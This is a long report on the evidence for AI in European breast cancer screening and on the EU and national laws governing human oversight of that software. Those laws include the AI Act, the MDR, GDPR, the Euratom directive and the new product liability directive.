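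Mistakes would also be hard to find. If a programme screened 100,000 women a year and the software cleared 60,000 of them without a radiologist reading their mammograms, radiologists could check a random 5% of those cleared. At 0.15 cancers per 1,000 examinations, that yearly sample of 3,000 would contain about one missed cancer every two years, too few to show whether the software was missing more than it should.

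The case for AI is weaker when it reads every examination alone. *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* (AuntMinnie) reports a Californian study in which AI working alone had a near-perfect negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who have no cancer, but almost doubled the recall rate. The negative predictive value is less impressive than it sounds, because clearing all 10,000 women in the example without looking would give 99.3%. The Danish study cited above found standalone software less accurate than radiologists, and notes that most studies with better results have a high risk of bias. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024), an Australian study, found that AI compares well with single radiologists but can't match a system of several readers.

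The low number of recalls for "AI alone" in Stockholm doesn't contradict this. Two radiologists still discussed every examination the software flagged, and they dismissed nearly three quarters of its alarms. They also knew whether colleagues had flagged the same woman, which they would not know if AI were the only first reader. The trial tested a system in which the software clears some women by itself and radiologists decide about the rest.

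Automation has gone further for chest X-rays than for mammograms. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. As with mammograms, the reasoning is that most images are normal, although the proportion is lower for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays with abnormal findings at between 1% and 20%.

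### How many radiologists Europe needs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later there are more radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed over 400, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He still believed he was right about the direction, but said he had been wrong about the timing.

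He was closer to right about image analysis than about jobs. The best software now ranks mammograms about as well as an average radiologist in several countries, but a study in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only a little over a third of their time reading images. Breast radiologists also examine recalled women, perform ultrasound scans and biopsies, see patients with symptoms, and plan treatment with surgeons and oncologists. Based on Norwegian figures from Hovda and colleagues, replacing one of the two readers would free less than 5% of breast radiologists' capacity, even before subtracting the time needed for any extra recalls.

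In *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, the British government suggested that needing one specialist per mammogram instead of two could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. By the same calculation as above, the time saved would be much smaller than this implies. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year. At 50 readings an hour, one fewer reading per woman would save 42,000 hours a year, the work of about 26 full-time staff. Shared among 300 specialists, that is about three hours a week each.

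Shortages are much bigger than that. The OECD and the European Commission estimated that in 2022 the EU lacked about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, and more than a third of its doctors are over 55. Comparable figures for unfilled radiologist posts across EU countries are hard to find. Europe has on average about 13 radiologists per 100,000 people, but the number varies widely between countries, and a country with plenty of radiologists may have few who read mammograms. The UK has only eight or nine. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, put the UK shortfall at 29% in 2024 and expected it to grow.

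This is why the Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomes the EDITH trial but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays for patients. The trial's timetable supports the warning, since a radiologist who starts specialist training today will probably have finished before the interval cancer results arrive. The figures on reading time also support it, but they are national averages. A small unit that loses one of its two or three readers can fall months behind with its invitations, and in such a unit a single reader with AI may keep the service open.

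Members of the European Parliament insisted at a public health committee hearing on 24 June 2026 that AI should support health professionals and not replace them, and Catarina Martins, a Portuguese member of The Left group, feared that people would expect AI to "alleviate us from the workforce crisis", according to the European Lung Foundation's *European politicians call for AI in healthcare to be used responsibly* (2026). The danger is real, because a finance ministry that expects software to fill the gap may fund fewer training places. In screening, studies have found that AI reduces the workload, but the EU's own plans may use up much of that reduction. If a programme invited 50% more women, as the wider age band would require, and cut its readings per woman by 44%, its radiologists would make only 16% fewer readings than now.

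### Where to keep the human

Evidence from the live studies supports the Commission's position. Every large gain in those studies came from software and radiologists working together, and radiologists dismissed most of the software's false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and triage tool but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. But this evidence mainly justifies requiring a human decision before any recall. It gives much weaker support for requiring a person to confirm that mammograms with very low scores are normal, which takes up nearly all the reading time. Strand holds that a radiologist must decide before any woman is recalled, but expects AI to take over most of the assessments in the longer term.

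European medical bodies ask for a "human in the loop", which does not necessarily mean that a person reads every examination. *Harnessing AI for Cancer Care in Europe* (Snoeckx, Eniu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the European Cancer Organisation, with contributions from staff of the European Society of Radiology. It describes the approach as active involvement of clinicians in developing and deploying AI tools. A programme could meet that description by having radiologists choose the software, set its cut-off and audit its results, while nobody read the low-risk examinations. The paper's requests for validation in each specialty, monitoring after a product goes on sale and clear legal responsibilities are more demanding. It also calls for at least half of cancer professionals to be confident in using AI by 2035. Its best argument is that patients will accept these tools only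 if someone is accountable for them, but that person need not read every image.

Some researchers think that a human check can make results worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign a case either to the software or to a radiologist than to have the software advise the radiologist. The breast radiologists in Strasbourg and Stockholm seem to have made the same mistake when they dismissed correct AI marks.

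This argument works only where the software is more accurate than the people it would overrule, on that programme's own images. Results vary so widely between programmes that few can assume this. Two radiologists also make partly different mistakes, whereas if a whole country used one product, every site would miss the same sort of tumour until somebody noticed. The economists' conclusion would fit a system in which software clears the plainly normal cases and people read the rest unaided. The German design is close to this, except that radiologists there still read every case.

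Women who attend screening tend to want a person involved, though not necessarily two. *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ongena, Yakar and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 922 Dutch women, 77.8% of whom agreed that a human check was necessary. Of those surveyed, 38% favoured AI as a second reader and 44% were neutral. Fewer supported triage, in which AI selects the mammograms that get a second reading, with 32% agreeing and 42% disagreeing. In an American survey of about 500 patients, published in 2025, 71% preferred AI as a second reader and fewer than 5% would accept it reading alone.

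Most respondents to surveys of this kind have never experienced what they are asked about, and their answers may change with experience or with the evidence mentioned in the question. A woman who learned that a low AI score carried less risk than the usual all-clear letter might answer differently. When women had an actual choice, in the MASAI trial, fewer than 0.2% opted out. However, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram in that trial, and staying in took no effort. EDITH researchers will record how many women opt out and plan to interview some of them about their reasons.

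## What EU law requires of human oversight

No EU rule requires a person to read every mammogram. The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act set conditions for the software and for the people who control it, but neither sets how many doctors must look at an image. Two other EU laws, on personal data and on medical X-rays, come closer to requiring a human decision about each woman. Explicit rules on who reads mammograms exist only at national level, in some countries.

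### What the manufacturer must prove

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) divides devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed cancer can kill, so one could argue for class III, but manufacturers have generally certified mammography software in class IIa or IIb. In classes IIa, IIb and III, the manufacturer's evidence must be examined by a notified body, a certification organisation appointed by a national authority.

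The certificate covers the software's intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer describes in the label, instructions and advertising. Marking suspicious areas for a radiologist and selecting the examinations that need only one radiologist are separate purposes, even if the same neural network does both. The second needs evidence of what happens when a programme removes a reader, which MASAI provides for one product. The MDR does not stop a manufacturer from seeking a certificate for software that works without a radiologist, as Oxipit did for chest X-rays.

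A programme that changes its reading rule should therefore check that the instructions cover the new rule. Under the MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. It is unclear whether a hospital does this merely by reorganising its readers. National law can be stricter. In Germany, for example, hospitals may use a device only for its intended purpose.

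After sale, manufacturers must also collect performance data, report serious incidents to the authorities, and write a safety report every year for class IIb devices or at least every two years for class IIa. A single interval cancer will rarely count as an incident, because every way of reading mammograms misses some cancers. These rules are meant to catch sudden changes in the software's behaviour, such as the tripled recall rate after the British machine upgrade. But the manufacturer will learn of such a change only if the screening programme notices and reports it.

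### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires of the software

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment. The MDR is one of those laws, so mammography software in class IIa or above is high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that device makers had long doubted whether the high-risk rules applied to them on top of the MDR, and that a political agreement in May 2026 settled the question.

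Article 14 covers human oversight. It obliges the provider, here the software company, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
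- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider must make these abilities possible, but the article does not require anyone to exercise them on every image. It requires oversight to match the system's risk, context and degree of autonomy, so lawmakers expected some high-risk systems to work more independently than others.

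Under Article 14 of the AI Act, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such rule for medical software, so it is hard to argue that the article implicitly requires double reading of mammograms.

On automation bias, the law only requires providers to enable readers to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. Providers could probably meet this duty with a warning in the instructions and some training. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, because even radiologists with many years' experience followed wrong AI advice in the experiments. The article also does not mention the opposite error of dismissing correct AI marks.

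The power to stop the system is easier to provide than to use. A programme that uses the triage rule described earlier would need about 82% more readings if it switched the software off and returned to double reading. Unless it has kept enough radiologists or can get help from a neighbouring region, it would have to keep using software it distrusts or postpone invitations.

### What hospitals must do

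The hospital or screening programme is the deployer under the AI Act. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it does not set the number of readers for each mammogram.

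Six months is too short for screening. In a programme that invites women every two years, even if interval cancers appeared at a steady rate, three quarters of them would be diagnosed after the hospital was allowed to delete the record of what the software had shown. To learn from missed cancers, a programme needs to keep the logs for a full screening interval, plus the time the cancer registry takes to report.

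Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. From February 2025, it required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The EU softened this duty in July 2026, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices, so the literacy duty is nearly all that the Act currently requires of a hospital that uses AI to read mammograms.

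The Act gives few rights to the women being screened. Deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, and those people can ask for an explanation. Both rights apply only to systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Screening software is high-risk because it is a medical device, and it is not on that list. A woman whose mammogram is scored by AI will therefore lack rights that a loan applicant scored by AI will have.

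### New dates for high-risk systems

The original AI Act would have applied the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, delayed this by a year. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 of the Act.

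| Date | What applies to AI in medical devices |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty, softened from 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide where device law makes AI Act duties unnecessary |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies for devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin, including Articles 14 and 26 |
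| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

The second date matters for oversight. The Commission must identify cases where the MDR or another product law already gives equal or better protection, and may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Article 14 is among the provisions it can limit, provided overall protection does not fall. The Commission cannot reduce hospitals' duties this way because the power does not cover Article 26. The Parliament and the Council can each block a decision to limit duties.

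The high-risk rules also exempt older systems. If a company sold a system before August 2028, neither the company nor its customers have to comply until the design changes significantly. Selling more copies of the same system does not end the exemption. The exemption may not last long for mammography software, since Vara replaced its underlying models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM. But it gives companies a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor. Public authorities' systems lose the exemption in 2030 regardless, although it is unclear whether a publicly owned hospital counts as a public authority here.

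A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification formally recognised by the EU, is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Until the rest are published, providers will have to work out for themselves what counts as effective oversight of AI that reads mammograms. The omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines covering deployers' duties, which would be a natural place to discuss single reading.

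Some critics of the delay think the Act is too strict, while others think it is too weak. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

### The proposal to take devices out of most of the AI Act

The 2028 date may never apply to mammography AI. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a reform of the device rules that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, such as aircraft and cars, and lawmakers are meant to write its requirements into each sector's own rules.

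If this became law, mammography software would still be classed as high-risk, but Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it, and on the wording of the Act, neither would the literacy duty. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would instead have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopted further rules under the MDR. This is a weaker obligation than the one for machinery, which the omnibus did move to Section B. The Commission must write the requirements into the machinery rules in time for August 2028.

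The Parliament had already tried to move devices through the omnibus. Its March 2026 position would have emptied Section A altogether, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The Council and Parliament dropped this for medical devices in their agreement of 7 May, but the Commission's separate reform is still going through, so the question is open again. The Parliament's public health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text.

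#### Arguments for and against the move

Manufacturers argue that the two sets of rules overlap. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the European industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. The MDR already requires its maker to show that the software is clinically valid and to manage its safety for as long as it is on the market. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a useful check for patients. BVMed, the German industry association, calls the move a more coherent solution than postponing the deadlines.

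Opponents fear that the requirements will be lost in the move from the AI Act to device law. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, argued against the Parliament's earlier attempt in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk duties, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, made a similar objection in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* in September 2026. On the day of the committee vote, it again warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

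Both sides have money at stake. Device makers would pay for a second set of paperwork, and some of the inspection companies earn fees for assessing devices.

The industry is right that the AI Act duplicates much of the manufacturer's work under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Both laws require risk management, a quality system and monitoring after sale, though the AI Act already lets companies combine these. Notified bodies for devices can also check the AI requirements during their normal assessment, so no separate certificate is necessary. But the MDR regulates manufacturers and contains few duties for hospitals and others who use devices. It has no counterpart to Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires someone with the right training and authority to oversee the system. The MDR's general requirements oblige manufacturers to reduce errors in use, but they mention neither automation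 bias nor a power to override the system.

Those are the parts of the AI Act most relevant to a policy that AI should support doctors. Lawmakers could address most of the industry's complaint by moving the manufacturer's duties into device law while keeping Article 26 in force for hospitals.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whatever happens to the AI Act. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The conditions are stricter for health data. An organisation may use it to make such a decision only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have suitable safeguards in either case.

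In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could lose their protection whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

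If software clears a woman and no doctor looks at her mammogram, the decision is almost certainly solely automated. Whether it affects her significantly is a little less clear, because for nearly all women the result is correct and welcome. But it delays treatment for the few cleared women who do have cancer. A court would probably consider what is at stake in a screening result, and programmes would be unwise to assume otherwise.

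Triage is a harder case after SCHUFA. A radiologist still decides, but only one radiologist reads a low-scoring examination, and the score may influence that reader. If radiologists approved every low-scoring examination automatically, the score would in effect be the decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

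The evidence suggests that radiologists do more than approve the software's output. In PRAIM they recalled some women whom the software had tagged "normal", and in MASAI they overruled most of its extra-high-risk flags. A programme can use its own recall figures to show that its doctors make the decisions. It is a warning sign if the recall rate among low-scoring women falls almost to zero, although a very good cut-off would produce the same pattern.

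The GDPR also partly fills the AI Act's gap on informing women. Screening programmes must tell women how their data will be used. If a decision is solely automated, programmes must also explain the logic involved and the likely consequences. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that this explanation must be understandable and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

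### Who is responsible for an X-ray

The EU law that comes closest to requiring a human reader is a radiation protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom. It requires every medical exposure to radiation to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to take that responsibility, so software cannot be one. The directive's definition of clinical responsibility includes "clinical evaluation of the outcome", which for a mammogram means deciding what the image shows.

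Under a strict interpretation, a practitioner must evaluate each woman's images, so standalone AI reading would break the rule. Under a looser one, the practitioner is responsible for the evaluation but can rely on a validated procedure to carry it out, much as doctors rely on automated blood tests. Neither interpretation requires a second reader. The directive's wording is consistent with both, and the Court of Justice has not had to choose between them. The directive's focus on individual exposures gives the strict interpretation some support, since a practitioner who never sees an image has little basis for evaluating the exposure's outcome.

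The directive also requires the health authority, together with medical societies, to provide a special justification for X-ray screening of healthy people. An authority that approved a screening programme on the assumption of double reading would have good reason to reassess the balance of benefit and harm before some images are left without a human reader.

### Countries that prescribe two doctors

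National law protects the second reader most directly. German screening rules require two doctors to judge each examination independently, which is why PRAIM kept both. German radiation law also prohibits X-raying healthy people to look for disease unless an ordinance allows it, and the ordinance for breast screening sets conditions for the programme. A German hospital could not decide on its own to use AI for triage or to replace a reader, as Capio S:t Göran did in Stockholm.

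France's organised programme uses a different form of double reading, in which a second radiologist rereads the mammograms that the first judged normal. AI triage there would remove this check for the women it was designed for, unless the software took over the second reader's role.

In Sweden and Denmark, regions decide how to read mammograms, so hospitals and regional programmes could change their workflow without a new law. EU law permits all these arrangements. A CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements, allows a product to be sold in Germany but does not entitle anyone to use it in place of a doctor there.

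### Three workflows under these rules

The next table lists what a programme would need for each of the main ways to reduce human reading. It includes both legal duties and steps that the evidence makes advisable. Some of the legal duties start only in 2028 and may lapse with the device reform.

| | Triage to one reader | AI as second reader | Software clears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Certificate that covers using the score to choose the number of readers | Certificate that covers an independent verdict | Certificate for use without a doctor, and a national law or explicit consent |
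| Staffing | Experienced readers who can send any examination to a colleague | Arbitrators who can recall a woman on the AI's verdict alone | A named clinician in charge, and enough readers to resume human reading |
| Logging | Score, cut-off, software version and the reader's verdict | Both verdicts and the result of arbitration | Score, cut-off and software version for every woman cleared |
| Information to women | That one doctor may read their mammogram | That one doctor and software will read it | That possibly no doctor will see it, and how to ask for one |
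| Monitoring | Interval cancers after single reading | Outcomes after arbitrators dismiss an AI alarm | Interval cancers among the women cleared |

EU law allows AI to triage examinations to a single reader, who is then the human Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to empower. Article 26 requires that this reader have authority. In practice, a reader who is uneasy about an examination the software scored low must be able to ask for a second opinion without having to justify the extra work. MASAI's requirement of more than two years' experience is a sensible minimum for competence, though no EU rule sets one. Information given to women is easy to get wrong, as the EDITH sheet's promise of at least two experts showed. A woman in a country where double reading is standard would reasonably assume that two doctors had cleared her.

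Using AI as the second reader meets the strict interpretation of the Euratom directive, because one doctor evaluates every examination. Where national law requires two doctors, the rules would have to change. Certification requires evidence for the software's verdict at a particular cut-off, and the programme has to check that cut-off on its own images. The main oversight problem is that people dismiss the software's alarms, and under Article 14 of the AI Act every dismissal would count as a successful use of the power to override. The programme can learn whether the dismissals were right only if it logs them and follows up the women.

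With good enough evidence, a manufacturer could probably obtain a device certificate for software that clears women without a human reading their mammograms. Article 14 would be harder to satisfy. People running the programme can exclude women with implants or symptoms, change the cut-off and switch the system off, and a regulator might accept this as oversight proportionate to a very low risk. But nobody can reverse the result in a "particular situation" without looking at it. The GDPR also requires consent or a law that authorises the decision, and the Euratom directive may require a doctor's evaluation even if the woman agrees to go without one.

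Relying on consent would reduce the savings. In the example of 10,000 women, clearing 6,000 by software saves 12,000 readings. If 60% of those women consented, the programme would save 7,200. In the Dutch survey, 22% of women did not agree that a human check was necessary. If only that share consented, the programme would save about 2,600. Consent must also be a free choice, so the programme would have to offer human reading to everyone else on equal terms. A national law with safeguards would preserve more of the savings and make parliament decide openly whether a doctor must see every mammogram.

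Monitoring would have to rely on the cancer registry, because rereading a small sample would find too few misses. If software cleared 60,000 women a year, the Norwegian figures suggest that about 53 would have an interval cancer that two radiologists would also have missed, and that the software would miss about nine more cancers that radiologists would have found. Chance alone could move that total of 62 by about 16 either way, so the programme could detect only a rise of a quarter or more in a single year's group, and would have to wait more than two years to see it.

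## Who is liable when a cancer is missed

Even a well-supervised programme misses some cancers. A woman who learns that her tumour was visible on an earlier mammogram can seek compensation in two ways. Under fault liability, which is governed by national law, she claims from the radiologist, or more often from the hospital or screening programme, and has to show that someone was careless. Under product liability, which is governed by an EU directive, she claims from the software's manufacturer and has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. She can bring both claims but can't collect twice for the same harm.

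### When a miss counts as negligence

A radiologist is negligent only if the reading fell below the standard of a competent colleague in the same situation. In screening, that colleague reads about one mammogram a minute, nearly all from healthy women, without knowing who will develop cancer. Missed cancers are much easier to see in hindsight. Going by the Swiss review of interval cancers, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would be negligent about three times a year if every miss visible in hindsight counted as negligence.

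Courts rely on expert witnesses to judge what a competent reader would have seen. The fairest test would be to mix the woman's mammogram with many normal ones and ask several radiologists to read them all without being told why. In practice the experts usually know that she had cancer, which makes the tumour look more obvious than it was.

The woman must also show that the delay harmed her, since some tumours need the same treatment even if they are found a year later. Germany, France and Sweden handle this differently.

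| | Germany | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must show | Care below the standard of a specialist | Fault by the doctor or hospital | That an experienced specialist would have made the diagnosis |
| How certain the link to her harm must be | Practically certain, but a gross error reverses the burden of proof | Certain that she lost a chance of a better outcome | More likely than not |
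| Compensation for a lost chance alone | None | A share of the full amount | None in principle |

Suppose a woman dies after a late diagnosis that reduced her chance of survival from 90% to 75%. Of 100 women diagnosed equally late, 25 would die, including ten who would have died even with a prompt diagnosis. The probability that the delay caused her death is therefore 15 in 25, or 60%. That would be enough to prove causation in Sweden. A German court would normally require more certainty, although it applies a lower standard to the later consequences of an injury that the family has already proved. If the late diagnosis had reduced her chance only to 82%, the probability would be 8 in 18, or 44%, and the claim for her death would fail in Sweden too. A French court could award a share of the full compensation in either case.

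### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction moved the date by a day, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith.

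Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 law covered software supplied on its own. The new directive treats software as a product, whether a hospital runs it on its own computers or over the internet, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. A hospital that develops software for its own use is a manufacturer too. If the developer is outside the EU, like the South Korean firm Lunit, a woman can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

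A manufacturer would probably struggle to argue that a risk score is only information for a doctor, and therefore not a product under the directive. The exclusion for information covers the content of files such as e-books, whereas lawmakers included software because running it can cause damage. In triage, the score also determines how many people look at the image.

Software placed on the market before 9 December stays under the old law until someone modifies it substantially. An update can count as a substantial modification, depending on the test in product safety rules. Manufacturers update their models often, so many programmes may move to the new regime within a few years. They may not know exactly when, because it is unclear which updates count as substantial.

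### What makes mammography software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the directive are relevant to mammography.

- **Purpose:** if a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts against it.
- **Foreseeable use:** this includes predictable human error, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Automation bias is also predictable, so a manufacturer can't easily reply that the radiologist should have ignored the score.
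- **Other products:** a manufacturer should allow for the equipment that customers will use with the software. That includes X-ray machines, whose upgrades can change the software's scores.
- **Learning and updates:** a manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale through software under its control.

Warnings in the instructions do not make an unsafe product safe. However, a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. For example, Transpara 2.1 gives its top score to more cancers than version 1.7 does, but a woman whose mammogram went through version 1.7 would need other evidence that version 1.7 was defective.

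Nobody expects the software to find every tumour, so a missed cancer does not prove a defect. Judges will have to decide which misses the public should expect. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, another law firm's survey, says court decisions clarifying the new rules will take some time. Once one court has found a defect, other women may benefit, because the directive lets a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective, and every copy of a software version is the same.

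### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The woman must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

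The hospital has much of the most useful evidence, including the images and the record of what the software showed. If the woman sues only the manufacturer, whether she can get this evidence from the hospital depends on national law. The software's automatic logs may also be gone by then, because the AI Act will let hospitals delete them after six months.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or breached safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Lawmakers explain that such a breach includes lacking a log function that the law requires. Once the woman has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. Late diagnosis is the typical result of software that overlooks tumours.

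The broadest presumption helps people who face "excessive difficulties" because a case is technically or scientifically complex. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Lawmakers' examples of complexity include innovative medical devices, machine learning and the inner workings of an AI system, which closely fit mammography software. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

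Draft laws in Sweden and Finland omit the word "excessive", which could make the presumption easier to obtain, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so a court may have to decide whether Sweden and Finland can omit the word. The European Justice Forum, a business organisation, complains that the presumptions are vague and wants the Commission to explain them.

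A manufacturer's defences include showing that the defect came from complying with a legal requirement, or that it probably arose after the sale. The directive removes the second defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates under the manufacturer's control. But the manufacturer may still escape liability for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the hospital failed to install it.

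For AI, a company's most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew, and it covers the whole period in which the company controls the product, which can be years for software that receives updates. If a study showed that a particular version missed many lobular cancers, the company could hardly claim afterwards that the weakness was undiscoverable. Countries may exclude this defence, as Finland does. Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

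A radiologist's carelessness does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the woman. The manufacturer may try to recover part of that compensation from the hospital under national law.

### Which harms count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. National law decides on payments for pain and suffering, but neither a contract nor a national ceiling can limit the manufacturer's liability to the woman. She must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

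Ordinary worry after a false alarm does not count as damage. Surgery for an overdiagnosed cancer is an injury in principle, but no woman can prove that her own tumour would have stayed harmless. A manufacturer therefore faces a much greater liability risk from missed cancers than from false alarms or overdiagnosis, which gives it a reason to set cut-offs low. Programmes that accept the default cut-off should take this into account.

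### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. At least five have passed laws to do so, but many will miss the deadline.

- Hungary was the first, in December 2025, and Croatia and Lithuania followed in June 2026, according to Reed Smith and Wolf Theiss.
- Slovakia has also passed its law.
- Germany's parliament voted on its bill on 8 October, as Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, had announced. A press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the bill passed. The new rules will cover AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

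Wolf Theiss reports that Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania had published drafts or bills by late November but had not adopted them. In late summer, Reed Smith listed drafts in Sweden and Denmark and found no public progress in Spain. Sweden, Denmark and Spain have tested AI in live screening, so the women most likely to have had an AI-supported mammogram may not be the first to benefit.

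If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a woman there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to products placed on the market after 8 December.

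### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault claims involving AI. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved carelessness, courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the carelessness led to what the AI did.

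The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council.

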